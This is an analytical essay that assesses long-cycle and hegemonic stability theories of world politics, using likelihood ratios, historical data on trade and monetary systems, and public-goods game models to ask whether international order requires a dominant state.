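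The last column shows how this would change the views of someone who initially gave the theory a 20 per cent chance of being true.

| Chance of each fit without a cycle | Likelihood ratio | Belief after five fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 30 per cent |
| 0.7 | 5.9 | 60 per cent |
| 0.5 | 32 | 89 per cent |

All three rows use the same historical record. They differ only in the freedom to choose, which is enough to change the evidence from weak to nearly convincing. If the theory allows exceptions, the ratio falls further. When a theory expects each fit with probability 0.9, and fits would occur just as often without cycles, the fits don't support the theory.

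We can roughly estimate which row applies to the claim about timing. By Modelski's dates, his four completed cycles last between 85 and 122 years, so fitting them to a regular cycle requires a tolerance of 20 years either side of the average. Goldstein's peaks in war deaths come about 49 years apart. If they were evenly spaced, a date chosen at random would fall within 20 years of one with probability 40/49, or about 0.8. Four such matches would give a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3. Modelski also requires a naval leader to emerge from each war, which makes a chance fit less likely and would raise the ratio. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that finding a great war roughly once a century is weak evidence when great wars are common.

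Rasler and Thompson's claim that every global war ends with a new concentration of power has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is true by definition. Their claim that leadership in new industries comes before leadership at sea could have a much higher ratio, because researchers can date the two leads separately.

Modelski's "imperial detour" is also likely to fit by accident. He argues that leading powers past their peak slip into imperial adventures, and compares the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 with Britain's Boer War. He finds parallels in a Portuguese expedition to Morocco, the Dutch conquest of Java and the American War of Independence. These are very different events, and a large seafaring state is likely to fight some overseas war in any half-century.

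Both illustrations assume independent cases, but each of Modelski's cases grew out of the one before. The Dutch rose by taking Portugal's spice trade, Britain entered its second cycle with the navy, colonies and bank credit of its first, and the United States rose as Britain's ally. Because all five cases come from the history of one group of Atlantic states, they may share causes that have nothing to do with a cycle. The dating also links them, since each cycle is defined to start when the previous one ends. If the five cases carried only as much information as two independent ones, the likelihood ratio in the strictest row would fall from 32 to 4.

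### What the theorists forecast

Forecasts remedy post hoc dating, because no one can fit a date to an outcome that has not happened yet. Goldstein and Modelski both published forecasts with dates decades ahead.

Goldstein, in *The Past and the Future*, identified a "danger zone" for great-power war from about 2000 to 2030, with the highest risk in the 2020s. Writing in 1986 and 1987, he dated the latest downturns in his long wave to around 1968 for production growth, 1975 for great-power war and 1980 for prices. If the downswing lasted about 25 years, production would pick up again in the mid-1990s, led by telecommunications, computers and perhaps biotechnology. War would follow some years later, once growth had enabled states to pay for it. He placed the greatest danger late in the upswing because great-power wars had usually peaked there before the 1930s, and because he saw no unresolved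 struggle over leadership that might bring war sooner.

Goldstein insisted that this was a projection of what would happen if past dynamics continued, not a prediction. In a footnote he called long cycles "particularly ill-suited to prediction", especially of hegemonic war. His reasons, which critics also raise, were that only a few instances exist, they all come from a single world system, and each lasts so long that the system may have changed before the next.

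The window has not closed, but even when it does, the result will be weak evidence. Suppose the normal chance of a great-power war in a decade is 10 per cent, and the theory raises it to 30 per cent for the 2020s. A peaceful decade then has probability 0.7 under the theory and 0.9 without it, a likelihood ratio of 0.78. Someone who gave the theory a 50 per cent chance of being right would lower that only to 44 per cent. A war would have a ratio of 3 and raise it to 75 per cent, though supporters of several other theories could claim the same war as evidence. The projection also does not depend on who the challenger is. Goldstein thought it possible, though debatable, that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years later, and the projected danger zone did not change.

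Modelski put the phase of coalition-building between 2000 and 2026 and the next decision about leadership between 2026 and 2050. Rasler and Thompson date the corresponding phase between 2030 and 2050. In the early 1990s Modelski also wrote that the world's democracies could be expected to become the focus of coalition-building by 2000. Ministers from more than 100 countries did meet in Warsaw that year to form a Community of Democracies. In 2005 Modelski admitted that the Community was not yet the focus of international organisation and suggested that "after 2000" would have been more precise, but that wording is less precise because it sets no deadline, so the forecast can never fail.

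### Succession without a global war

In all of Modelski's past cases, leadership changed hands or was renewed through a global war, but he now allows the next succession to happen without one. This change could improve the theory by explaining when the old rule stops applying, or it could merely protect the theory from a result that would otherwise count against it.

Modelski was calling for political innovations to replace global war in 1979, and by 1984 he described the long cycle as a political cycle and not a war cycle. The next war was still decades away on his theory, so he did not add the possibility of a replacement to rescue a failed forecast. He reasons that a direct challenge would be pointless if democracies formed a cohesive community with most of the world's military, economic and technological resources. If the world instead divides into several poles, he expects a greater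 danger of large-scale war. A global war against a united and far stronger democratic community would therefore count against his argument.

Rasler and Thompson also specify what might have changed. Perhaps no single economy can monopolise new technology any longer, or a third world war would be too irrational to fight. Perhaps the Second World War ended the process by which struggles for control of Europe grew into struggles over the world economy. Or the old pattern may continue, with its most dangerous conflicts in East Asia instead of Europe. They see little sign that new technology has become harder to monopolise. They also suspect it may be wishful thinking to expect the irrationality of war to prevent one, since past challengers repeatedly fought on several fronts when it was irrational to do so. They think Europe has become less dangerous but are unsure whether China will take a similar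 path to Europe's earlier challengers.

These accounts refine the theory's explanation of war, but they weaken its forecast. A global war has a date, a winner and a loser, but Modelski does not say what event would mark a peaceful succession, how cohesive the democracies must be, or how large a lead they need. After 2050 an analyst could choose a treaty, an arms race or a vote at the United Nations as the deciding event. If the United States were still the strongest state in 2050, the analyst could count this as the second American term that Modelski thinks most likely, but someone who had never heard of long cycles could describe the same result as no change.

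The forecast would regain some of its force if Modelski's followers fixed a marker in advance, such as a given share of naval power or of output in new industries. Rasler and Thompson instead call the search for strict periodicity misguided because, they say, no one really argues for it. Their reply answers the spectral tests but gives up the claim about timing that made the theory unusually open to refutation.

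### A lens and a clock

Mandle offers a more modest defence, using the long cycle to interpret events rather than forecast them. He tested his comparison between Britain before the First World War and the United States today by tracking several measures of power in each leader and its challenger. The measures include naval tonnage, an index of overall military power, and a composite index of population, industry and military resources. The table gives shares of the world total, in per cent, at the start and end of each period.

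| Measure | Britain, 1885–1914 | Germany, 1885–1914 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | 21.6 to 13.8 | 11.4 to 15.8 | 15.3 to 13.3 (2002–2016) | 15.4 to 23.1 (2002–2016) |
| Naval tonnage | 29.9 to 31.8 | 5.7 to 13.7 | 44.6 to 40.8 (2010–2020) | 4.8 to 9.5 (2000–2020) |
| Military power | 18.4 to 20.0 | 5.7 to 12.6 | 21.3 to 19.6 (2000–2022) | 5.5 to 7.6 (2000–2022) |

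Mandle expected Britain and the United States to decline at similar rates, but they did not. Britain lost ground faster on the composite index, but its share of naval tonnage rose slightly while the American share fell. Neither country's share of military power changed by a statistically significant amount. He concluded that the long cycle may not accurately describe how leaders decline, and that the two cases resemble each other in the rise of the challengers.

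Even that resemblance is partial. Germany's share of naval tonnage rose by about 0.28 percentage points a year and China's by a similar 0.24. But China's share of the composite index rose almost four times as fast as Germany's had, and its share of military power rose less than half as fast. Mandle's printed rates make the two countries' growth in military power look equal, but those rates are rounded to a single digit and are about a tenth of what his own shares imply.

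Mandle also finds a difference in motive. German leaders had a reason to fight early because they feared that Russia would soon overtake them, whereas China may be able to keep rising within the present order and so have less reason to fight. He accepts that only hindsight can show whether the American decline is the phase that leads to a global war. Using the cycle to make this comparison is fair, since the comparison could fail and partly did. But a writer who borrows the cycle's dates is again using it to predict when events will happen.

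*American Hegemony at a Critical Juncture, Lessons from History's Great Powers* (Patel, Hansmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate where the United States is in its rise and decline by comparing it with 29 empires since 600 BC, each of which controlled more than 1.2 million square miles. The study records when each empire began, reached its greatest size and ended, and fits a cubic curve to its territory over time. It then rescales the curves to a common length, averages them, and applies the result to the United States, with 1898 as the start of its rise and 2001 as its turning point.

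| Empires in the average | Projected end of American dominance |
|---|---|
| Six of the industrial age | 2032 |
| Six largest | 2067 |
| All 29 | 2122 |

The answers span 90 years. Patel and colleagues consider the two earlier dates the most relevant, but these estimates are not independent, because four empires appear in both groups of six. Changing a single assumption can also shift both dates. If the Spanish Empire ended in 1898 instead of about 1836, they move back by ten years. If the empires took 10 per cent longer to reach their peaks, American dominance could end as much as 24 years earlier.

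The American turning point matters even more. Patel and colleagues chose 2001 because of the September 11 attacks, China's entry into the World Trade Organization and a falling American share of the world economy, but Goldstein dates the high point of American power to the years after the Second World War. If the curves stretch with the length of the rise, a peak in 1945 would mean that American dominance had already ended in 1959, 1975 or 2000, depending on the group of empires.

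The method also guarantees a forecast of American decline, because every empire in the average had already ended and so every curve comes down. The study measures past empires by their land but the United States, whose power has never depended mainly on holding territory, by its economic weight. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this and list other limitations, including sudden shocks and the smoothing of the curves.

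To supplement the curves, they searched histories of eight of these empires for explanations of their decline and found 13 recurring markers, such as military overextension and internal division. They did not check how often the same markers appeared while empires were rising. Britain, for example, lost its American colonies and fought expensive wars in the century before its power peaked. If a marker is equally common in rising and falling states, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence of decline, however many fallen empires displayed it.

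Patel and colleagues reached a sample of 29 by loosening the criteria, which weakens it as an answer to the small-N problem. They included any empire above the size threshold without asking whether it had dominated its international system. By their own account, the Ottoman Empire had to negotiate the rules with other powers and so was not a hegemon.

Graham Allison made a similar trade-off in *Destined for War* (2017), which Mandle cites for his comparison of Britain and Germany. Allison listed 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. To reach 16, he included regional rivalries, such as Sweden's with the Habsburgs, and the peaceful rise of Germany within Europe since the 1990s. He also split the two world wars, which Modelski counts as a single case, into separate contests between Germany and its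 neighbours in each war and between Japan and the United States. Even if all 16 cases were independent, the 95 per cent lower bound on the rate of war would be about 52 per cent, slightly below the bound from five fits in five.

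## Did world trade and money follow British and American dominance?

From 1820 to the early 1970s, the openness of world trade followed the rise and decline of the leading state only about half the time. Trade opened while Britain was rising in the nineteenth century, and again when the United States was far ahead after 1945. But it also opened while each country was losing its lead, and it closed between the world wars, when the United States already had the largest economy. A dominant country made monetary cooperation easier but seldom kept the monetary system running by itself.

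### Krasner's six periods

Later writers have argued over the test in Krasner's 1976 article. He judged openness by tariffs, trade relative to national income, and trade within regional blocs. He detected blocs with an index that compares two partners' trade with the amount expected from their shares of world trade. He then compared these trends with the position of the leading state. The last column gives his verdicts.

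| Period | Trade | Leading state | Does dominance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | opening | Britain, rising | yes |
| 1880–1900 | closing modestly | Britain, declining | yes |
| 1900–1913 | opening | Britain, declining | not fully |
| 1919–1939 | closing | United States, rising | not fully |
| 1945–1960 | opening | United States, far ahead | yes |
| 1960 to the early 1970s | opening | United States, declining | not fully |

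Krasner judged the argument "fairly well, but not perfectly, confirmed". It matched three of his six periods, a modest result, since tossing a coin for each period would also produce three matches on average. He also used the trade data to set most of the boundaries between periods, which gave him some freedom to find a fit.

Some periods contradict the theory only in part. Between 1900 and 1913 trade grew but tariffs did not fall, and Krasner attributes the growth to a burst of European lending that paid for exports. For the interwar years, he wonders whether the United States was dominant enough to open the system. Its share of world trade was only 26 per cent larger than the next largest country's, whereas Britain's had been about twice its nearest rival's in the late nineteenth century.

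The periods that fit the theory also do so only partly. After 1945 tariffs fell and trade recovered well above its interwar level, but in the larger economies it then stalled as a share of income until about 1960. All four pairs of trading partners in Krasner's data were more tied to each other in 1954 than in 1938. Trade shares rose strongly and these ties loosened mainly after 1960, when the American lead was already shrinking. So on two of his three measures, much of the post-war opening came in a period that he counts as a misfit.

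His figures for power raise another difficulty. Each number below is the leading state's value divided by the highest value among all other states, so a number under 1 means another state was ahead. Some of the data come from neighbouring years.

| | Income per head | Size of economy | Share of world trade | Share of world investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1860 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 2.01 | no data |
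| Britain, 1880 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 2.22 | 1.93 |
| Britain, 1900 | 1.05 | 0.58 | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| Britain, 1913 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| United States, 1928 | 1.51 | 3.22 | 1.26 | 1.55 |
| United States, 1950 | 1.78 | 3.15 | 1.44 | 7.42 |
| United States, 1960 | 2.05 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 6.60 |
| United States, 1972 | 1.31 | no data | 1.18 | no data |

In 1860, when Britain and France signed the treaty that began the age of free trade, Britain had a smaller economy and a lower income per head than the United States. Britain was dominant in commerce, but that dominance barely declined between 1880 and 1900. Its share of world trade stayed at more than twice its nearest rival's, and its lead in foreign investment grew. Krasner can link the turn away from open trade in those years to a British decline only by measuring income and size, and the United States had overtaken Britain in size before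 that decline began.

The American figures for 1928 and 1950 are also awkward for the theory. The American economy was about three times the size of the next largest in both years. By 1950 the country's lead in trade had grown only a little, though its lead in foreign investment had grown enormously. Yet the United States raised tariffs in 1922 and 1930, then negotiated them down in the years after 1945. Unless investment matters far more than the other three measures, the difference in power looks too small to explain the reversal in policy.

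### The price of a lag

Krasner saw that trade policy had not changed in step with relative power, so he amended his theory. In the revised version, governments change trade policy when a shock pushes them to, not each time their relative power changes. The new policy strengthens the groups that profit from it, and those groups defend it until another shock makes it unworkable.

He supports this with evidence about particular institutions. The Irish potato famine prompted Britain to abolish the Corn Laws, its tariffs on grain, in 1846. Free trade then enriched exporters and City of London bankers, and eventually weakened the farmers who would have demanded protection. International banking houses dominated the board of the Bank of England, so the Bank set monetary policy with the world economy in mind even when British industry needed help. In the United States, a century of protection had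 built up industries that competed with imports. Congressional committees set the tariffs and tended to settle disputes between industries by raising protection for all of them. Congress gave the president more of this power only after the Depression.

Krasner's amendment, which allows trade policy to lag behind changes in power, is plausible history, but it removes much of the theory's content. Britain's relative position peaked around 1880, and it did not give up free trade until 1932, about 50 years later. The United States took the economic lead after the First World War but made its first real move towards openness in 1934, and major cuts in protection came only after 1945. Krasner does not say how long a lag can last, so the amended theory fits both a declining leader that keeps its markets open and a rising leader that keeps them closed.

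The amended account also relies on crises for much of its explanation. It allows that a state may have both the power and the interest to open the world economy and still do nothing for decades, until a famine, slump or war changes its politics. Krasner did draw one risky prediction from it, that American policy would remain open until the government met an external event it could not control, such as a worldwide deflation or a drought on the Great Plains. But the account is little help in predicting how a newly dominant state would use its power unless one also knows the state's domestic politics and when the next crisis will come.

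### Did Britain make Europe lower its tariffs?

The years from 1820 to 1879 are Krasner's best case, because Britain rose while European tariffs fell. But British dominance explains the tariff cuts only if something Britain did helped cause them. In *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, the political scientist Timothy McKeown (1983) looked for evidence of this and concluded that British behaviour was mostly inconsistent with the theory.

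A dominant state can use linkage, making help or harm in one area depend on concessions in another. Britain had the navy and the market to do this, yet in a detailed history of British commercial policy, McKeown found only one clear example. In 1836 Britain warned Portugal that higher tariffs might make Britain "extremely indifferent" to Portuguese security, but Portugal raised them anyway.

Krasner offers a partial answer, which is that power can work without threats. By his account, Napoleon III agreed to the treaty of 1860 more to improve relations with Britain than for its economic effects. Britain's strength made good relations valuable, and the treaty led to a series of others across Europe. This mechanism is weaker than the theory usually assumes, because it depended on one French ruler's diplomatic aims at one moment. It also did not extend beyond Europe, and neither the United States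 nor Russia, both protectionist, took part.

British force did open weaker countries to trade. The political scientist Arthur Stein, in *The hegemon's dilemma* (1984), cites Turkey in 1838 and China in 1842. But the resulting arrangements often did not lower tariffs on both sides. Even some of Britain's own colonies chose protective tariffs once it let them decide.

McKeown proposed that tariffs instead follow a "political business cycle". In this account, firms and workers demand protection from imports during a slump, and governments that want to stay in office give in; in good times, the demand weakens. This would explain why so many European states raised tariffs in the late 1870s, during a long depression and a surge in cheap grain imports from the American Midwest, regardless of Britain's rank.

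The growth figures that Stein cites only partly support this explanation. According to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, European output grew by about 2 per cent a year from the early 1840s to the late 1860s, by 1 per cent from then until about 1890, and by 2.4 per cent up to 1913. Tariffs rose in the slow middle period, as McKeown's account requires. But Angus Maddison's figures show growth of 2.2 per cent from 1870 to 1890 and 2.1 per cent from 1890 to 1913, with no slow period. Both sets of figures show healthy growth after 1900, yet tariffs stayed where they were. Stein adds that the business cycle may explain why trade closes under a dominant state but not why that state seeks openness when times are good.

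### What the leader had to concede

Stein argues that no state can create a liberal trading system by itself, because states lower tariffs by bargaining with each other and a leader needs partners willing to sign. To get agreements, Britain and later the United States accepted terms that favoured the other side and even allowed discrimination against their own goods.

The United States wanted to end imperial preference, the lower tariffs that Britain and its dominions gave each other, but the post-war trade agreements let existing preferences stand, including American ones for Cuba and the Philippines. Western European governments discriminated against American goods through the 1940s and 1950s because they were short of dollars. Stein notes that the United States tolerated cheating even on these lopsided terms and rarely used its right to retaliate. Krasner attributes this tolerance to the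 Cold War, arguing that American governments accepted the Common Market and Japanese import restrictions to keep Western Europe and Japan in the American sphere.

The dilemma in Stein's title follows from these bargains. Freer trade makes the leader richer, but it may enrich the others faster. The leader then has to choose between maximizing its own income and protecting its lead, and dominance alone does not determine which it will choose.

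Stein's account also weakens the idea that open trade was a public good. Members of the 1860s treaty network promised each other their best tariff rates, but outsiders had no claim to those rates. After 1945, the charter of the proposed International Trade Organization would have forbidden members to extend their concessions to non-members. If states can withhold a benefit from outsiders, members can threaten exclusion to make each other contribute, so the benefit does not need a single provider as Kindleberger's stability does. Stein accepts that outsiders may still have gained from the general growth of trade.

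If Stein is right about the late nineteenth century, one of Krasner's matches becomes doubtful. Germany's tariff of 1879 was moderate, and Bismarck wanted it partly to give the new empire its own revenue. Most of the new duties on farm goods fell on countries outside the treaty network, chiefly the United States. France's tariff law of the 1890s set maximum and minimum rates, but only Portuguese goods faced the maximum throughout. On this reading, European trade closed much less after 1879 than the tariff laws suggest, and the network survived Britain's relative decline until war broke it up in 1914. Stein concludes that a liberal trading system can survive its leader's decline and that only a complete break in political relations, such as a war, can destroy it.

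### Mansfield's statistical test

In *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade* (1992), the political scientist Edward Mansfield tried to separate the possible causes of changes in world trade using regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. His data run from 1850 to 1965, mostly at five-year intervals. He measured power, then the level of world trade one, three or five years later, and controlled for world income and wars between major powers.

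Mansfield's main innovation was to separate hegemony from the concentration of power. He coded hegemony as present or absent, but measured concentration as a matter of degree, based on how unequally resources such as energy consumption and iron and steel production were distributed among the major powers. Power can be highly concentrated without a hegemon if two equally strong states are much stronger than the rest. His concentration index uses the same formula that Modelski and Thompson applied to navies.

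He took his dates for hegemony from Gilpin and Wallerstein, who disagree about Britain. Gilpin counts Britain as hegemonic from 1815 to 1914, while Wallerstein dates the end of its hegemony to 1873. Both count the United States as hegemonic from 1945 until after the data end. Any difference between the two sets of results therefore comes from how Britain is classified between 1873 and 1914, the same years over which Krasner and Stein disagree.

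Mansfield's result for hegemony was fragile. He tested six versions of the model, combining two sets of dates with three time lags. Only one version, with Gilpin's dates and a three-year lag, showed a statistically significant effect for every factor. With Gilpin's dates and a one-year lag, an association between hegemony and trade at least as strong as the one he found would arise about 14 per cent of the time if hegemony had no effect. Correcting for links between successive errors lowered this to 8 per cent, still above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

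Mansfield included both the concentration index and its square, which allowed its relation with trade to curve. Later accounts of his work usually describe the curve as a U, with more trade when power was either widely spread or highly concentrated and less in between. One explanation relies on the optimal tariff, which a large buyer can use to push down the price it pays for imports. When power is widely spread, no state buys enough to gain from such a tariff. At middling levels of concentration, several states do, and they may all impose tariffs on each other. When one state is much larger than the rest, only that state could gain, and Britain and the United States often chose not to impose such a tariff.

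A U-shaped curve fits Krasner's original scheme, which also allowed for openness without a hegemon. It gives less support to the view that openness requires a dominant state, because one arm of the curve represents openness without one.

Mansfield's model had nine explanatory variables but only about two dozen observations, taken at five-year intervals between 1850 and 1965. It passed a test of whether the relations found before the Second World War also held afterwards, but that test used only four post-war observations. The list of major powers used to calculate the index leaves out the United States until 1898, although the US economy was larger than Britain's by 1860. Mansfield also measured trade flows rather than tariffs, because tariff data were lacking, and acknowledged that the model leaves out domestic politics.

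### Who kept the monetary system stable?

The usual argument about money is that the gold standard worked before 1914 because Britain ran it and the Bretton Woods system worked because the United States ran it, while the interwar years had no leader. The economist Barry Eichengreen (1987) tested this argument against the historical record in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*. He defined a hegemon as a country with far more market power than any rival, like a dominant firm in an industry.

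He began with a simple game to see whether a large country could hold others to a system of fixed exchange rates. In the game, a country can take 6 units of output from another by devaluing its currency, but each devaluation costs the world 10 units through monetary disorder, shared in proportion to size. If the two countries are equal, the first gains 6, bears 5 of the cost, and comes out 1 ahead. But the second can win back its 6 by devaluing too, at an extra cost of 5, so it will retaliate. Each then ends up 10 worse off than at the start, and since both can foresee this, neither devalues.

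If one country instead has nine-tenths of world output, the small country bears only 1 unit of the cost, so devaluing leaves it 5 ahead. The large country could win back 6 by retaliating, but it would bear another 9 in costs, so it does nothing. The dominant state in this game is the least able to punish defectors, but it can pay them not to devalue. The devaluation is worth 5 to the small country and costs the large one 15, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off than a devaluation would. Eichengreen concedes that small countries may depend more on trade and so suffer more from disorder, which would make them less likely to defect. His result fits Stein's account of a leader that buys cooperation with concessions.

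Countries joined Britain on the gold standard in the 1870s because new silver discoveries threatened to cause inflation where money was tied to silver, not because Britain pressured them. Britain had officially adopted gold in 1821 and remained almost alone for half a century. The London price of silver stayed within 2 per cent of its 1814 level until 1870, then fell by a quarter by 1891. Britain's example and the wish to borrow in London also encouraged countries to join, but they adapted the system to their own needs.

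Once the gold standard was running, the Bank of England had unusual power. When it raised its interest rate, money flowed to London from around the world, and other central banks usually adjusted their rates to match. Eichengreen accepts that this gave them a common reference for setting rates, but it worked because they all put defending their gold reserves ahead of domestic aims. The European centres also protected themselves by drawing funds from Latin America and other poorer regions, which suffered most of the crises. He therefore describes Europe as collectively dominating the periphery. In the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907, the Bank of England was in a position to borrow from others, above all Paris, rather than lend.

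The interwar years provide his best evidence for the theory. No central bank was strong enough to lead, and each raised its interest rate to attract gold from the others. France's share of the world's monetary gold rose from 13 per cent in 1928 to 28 per cent in 1932, when France and the United States together held nearly 63 per cent. Other countries had to restrict credit and let prices fall. But after the Russian Revolution and the spread of socialism, central banks could no longer ignore unemployment in order to defend their currencies, and even a dominant Britain would have faced this pressure.

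Under Bretton Woods the United States came closest to the role the theory describes. Between 1948 and 1952 it gave Europe $11.6 billion through the Marshall Plan, and it accepted European and Japanese exports while Europe and Japan discriminated against American goods. Yet Britain had won real concessions in the 1944 negotiations, although it was exhausted by war and dependent on American credit. These included the right to devalue in certain conditions and to control capital movements. By the 1960s the United States needed help. The Group of Ten, a club of the main industrial countries, organised rescues for currencies in trouble. When speculators bet against the dollar after Britain devalued in 1967, other governments joined the United States in selling gold to hold its official price, though they could have profited by buying it. The United States still carried most of the burden, supplying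 $2.2 billion of the $3 billion in gold sold over about four months.

Dominance of this kind also tends to weaken itself. As the world economy grew, countries needed more reserves, which they built up mainly in dollars because gold production was too slow. The United States had promised to exchange those dollars for gold at a fixed price, and the promise became less believable as it supplied more of them. By 1965, foreign governments' claims on the United States exceeded its gold stock. Eichengreen thinks the same problem would eventually have undermined the pre-1914 gold standard, even without a war.

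### Kindleberger and the Depression

Kindleberger's defenders can reply that these cases of cooperation all come from calm times or from periods when a strong economy stood in the background. The theory's real test is a general crisis with no leader, like the one from 1929 to 1933, when no country performed any of the leader's tasks.

During the 1920s, Germany used American loans to pay reparations to Britain and France, which used the reparations to pay their war debts to the United States. When American lending shrank at the end of the decade, these payments broke down. Countries that depended on exporting food and raw materials lost both their loans and their customers, and some left the gold standard as early as 1929. In 1930 the United States raised its tariff and other countries followed. In 1931 the panic reached central Europe and then London. Britain left the gold standard that September,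 and about two dozen countries devalued soon afterwards. In 1933 governments planned a conference in London to rebuild the system, but Roosevelt undercut the talks by taking the dollar off gold before they opened.

The comparison with the years after 1945 strengthens the case. The United States again faced a devastated Europe, but this time it lent on a large scale and kept its market open, and a generation of growth followed. *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis* (Eichengreen 1996) also takes the underlying worry about financial panics seriously, and rejects the common view that the efficient-markets hypothesis leaves that worry without a basis in economic theory.

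In his earlier paper, however, Eichengreen questions whether a leader could have stopped the crisis of 1931. Britain quickly raised $650 million in New York and Paris. In total, a group of creditors made about $1 billion in emergency loans to countries in difficulty, roughly a tenth of all short-term international debt. If investors had merely lost their nerve, a larger loan might have saved the pound, but he judges that it would have had to be extremely large by the standards of British lending before 1914 or American lending after 1944. If the pound's weakness had deeper causes, even a willing leader could only have delayed its fall.

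The Depression is also an odd example of a world without a hegemon, because by Krasner's figures the United States in 1928 ranked first in income, size, trade and foreign lending. Kindleberger says it was unwilling to lead. He may well be right, but then the problem was American policy rather than a lack of American power. If a state counts as a leader only when it behaves like one, that behaviour cannot be evidence of what dominance does.

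The Depression alone cannot show that the lack of a leader caused the collapse, because too much else was different about the 1930s. Governments had inherited war debts and reparations, and several had fixed their currencies at the wrong rates in the 1920s. Central banks held reserves in both sterling and dollars, so they could abandon one for the other. Any of these might have turned a recession into a collapse even with a leader. Suppose a slump this deep was certain without a leader and had an even chance with one. The Depression would then have a likelihood ratio of only 2, enough to raise someone's belief in the theory from 50 to 67 per cent.

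To strengthen their case, Kindleberger's supporters would need to compare other severe crises, some with a willing leader and some without. The panic of 1873 struck when Britain was near its peak, and the long depression that followed helped bring back tariffs. The rescues of the 1960s succeeded through joint action, but the United States was still the largest economy, and the shocks were far milder than those of 1931.

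## Why might cooperation not need a dominant state?

A few sizeable states can supply international order together, without a hegemon, if each knows that the effort will fail without its contribution. They do better if they deal with each other often and already share rules. These are claims about logic, so their truth does not depend on historical facts such as what happened to tariffs in 1880. Cohen similarly separates the debate over whether American dominance was declining from the debate over whether dominance was the key to stability.

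### A group that can pay

Kindleberger's case for a single stabiliser draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that large groups rarely supply public goods but that small ones can. Keohane points out in *After Hegemony* (1984) that Olson thought a small group could succeed in two ways. One member might care enough to supply the good alone, which is the only case Kindleberger uses, or a few members might watch each other and make their contributions depend on what the rest did.

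Some versions of hegemonic stability theory describe a benevolent leader and others a coercive one. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) argues that both need the same two assumptions: the issue at stake must be a public good, and states must be unable to act collectively. If a small group of states can act collectively, the theory fails even for public goods.

Suppose keeping the world economy in order costs 100, and every state benefits whether or not it pays. The table shows which states would find it worthwhile to pay if those that pay split the cost equally.

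| What each state gains from order | Who can pay and still profit | Can anyone ride free? |
|---|---|---|
| One state gains 110 | that state alone | yes, every other state |
| Three states gain 40 each | only all three together | no |
| Three states gain 60 each | any two | yes, the third |
| Five states gain 40 each | any three | yes, the other two |

The state that gains 110 pays the full cost of 100 alone and keeps 10. None of the three states that gain 40 would pay alone, because it would lose 60. If two of them split the cost, each would pay 50 and lose 10. But if all three share it, each pays about 33 and keeps about 7. Each knows that the other two will stop paying if it does, so it cannot gain by dropping out.

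Larger gains can make agreement harder. If three states each gain 40 from a public good, each needs only assurance that the others will pay. If each gains 60, any two can afford the cost, so all three may hold out, hoping to free ride, as in a game of chicken. Hovi (1986) makes the general point in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* that public goods create several kinds of problem.

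The pessimistic view is strongest when states can provide order in small pieces. If each piece costs 10 and gives each of three states 4, it is worth 12 to the group, but no state will provide one alone, even if the others are providing theirs. To get the benefit, the states need a way to make each contribution depend on the others.

### Why a leader's decline can help

A dominant state that pays for everything gives the others no reason to contribute. Suppose a leader gains 110 from order and two smaller states gain 10 each. Later the leader declines and the others grow, so their gains become 60, 35 and 35, and the total is still 130. In this second period, the states divide the cost in proportion to their gains.

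| | Leader | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Before: gains | 110 | 10 |
| Before: pays | 100 | 0 |
| Before: keeps | 10 | 10 |
| After: gains | 60 | 35 |
| After: pays | 46 | 27 |
| After: keeps | 14 | 8 |

Before the leader's decline, a smaller state that refused to contribute lost nothing. After it, refusal would leave two states with a combined gain of 95, which is too little to cover the cost, so order would collapse and the refusing state would lose its own gain of 8. Even the leader ends up better off, because its contribution has fallen by more than its gain has.

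Snidal goes further and concludes that a leader's decline may produce a better and more fairly distributed outcome for the group as a whole. A leader acting alone weighs only its own benefit against the cost, so it would turn down an improvement that cost 50 and gave it 40, even if two other states gained 10 each and the total benefit was 60. A coalition that already shared costs could fund the improvement. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can outlast hegemony but thought Snidal's argument for this was ill-founded, and offered a different model to support the claim.

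Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, found that a leader's decline also changes the kind of cooperation states get. In their model, a leader repeatedly chooses which states should contribute to a public good and how much effort to demand from each. If a member shirks, production stops for several rounds. A strong leader generally gathers a small group of states that each contribute a lot, and as it weakens, more states take part but each contributes less. Small states are the first to drop out when the leader demands more, because the same effort is as much of a burden for them as for a large state but produces less of the public good.

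The trade-off between broad and deep cooperation depends on the mix of large and small states. Stone and colleagues compared three hypothetical worlds of the same total size, and in one of them the leader could ask more of its partners every time the coalition grew. Their results also depend on requiring equal effort from every member. If the leader could set a separate quota for each country, every country would take part. A broad, shallow coalition may be good enough for setting rules on customs forms, but it is less suited to emergency lending, which requires a few large contributions quickly.

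### Is open trade a public good?

Snidal also doubts the other assumption, that international regimes provide public goods. According to Keohane, Snidal had argued by 1979 that the benefits of regimes rarely meet the definition of a public good, because members can usually exclude outsiders. Only members of the International Energy Agency, a club of oil-importing countries, can draw on its emergency oil-sharing scheme. Countries that reject the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) have no right to the lower tariffs its members give each other. Stein found the same kind of exclusion in the trade bargains of both centuries.

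A hegemon is less necessary when the states that pay for a benefit can exclude those that don't. In the case of five states that gain 40 each, two could free-ride on the other three. If the payers could exclude them, each state would have to choose between paying 20 for a benefit of 40 and getting nothing.

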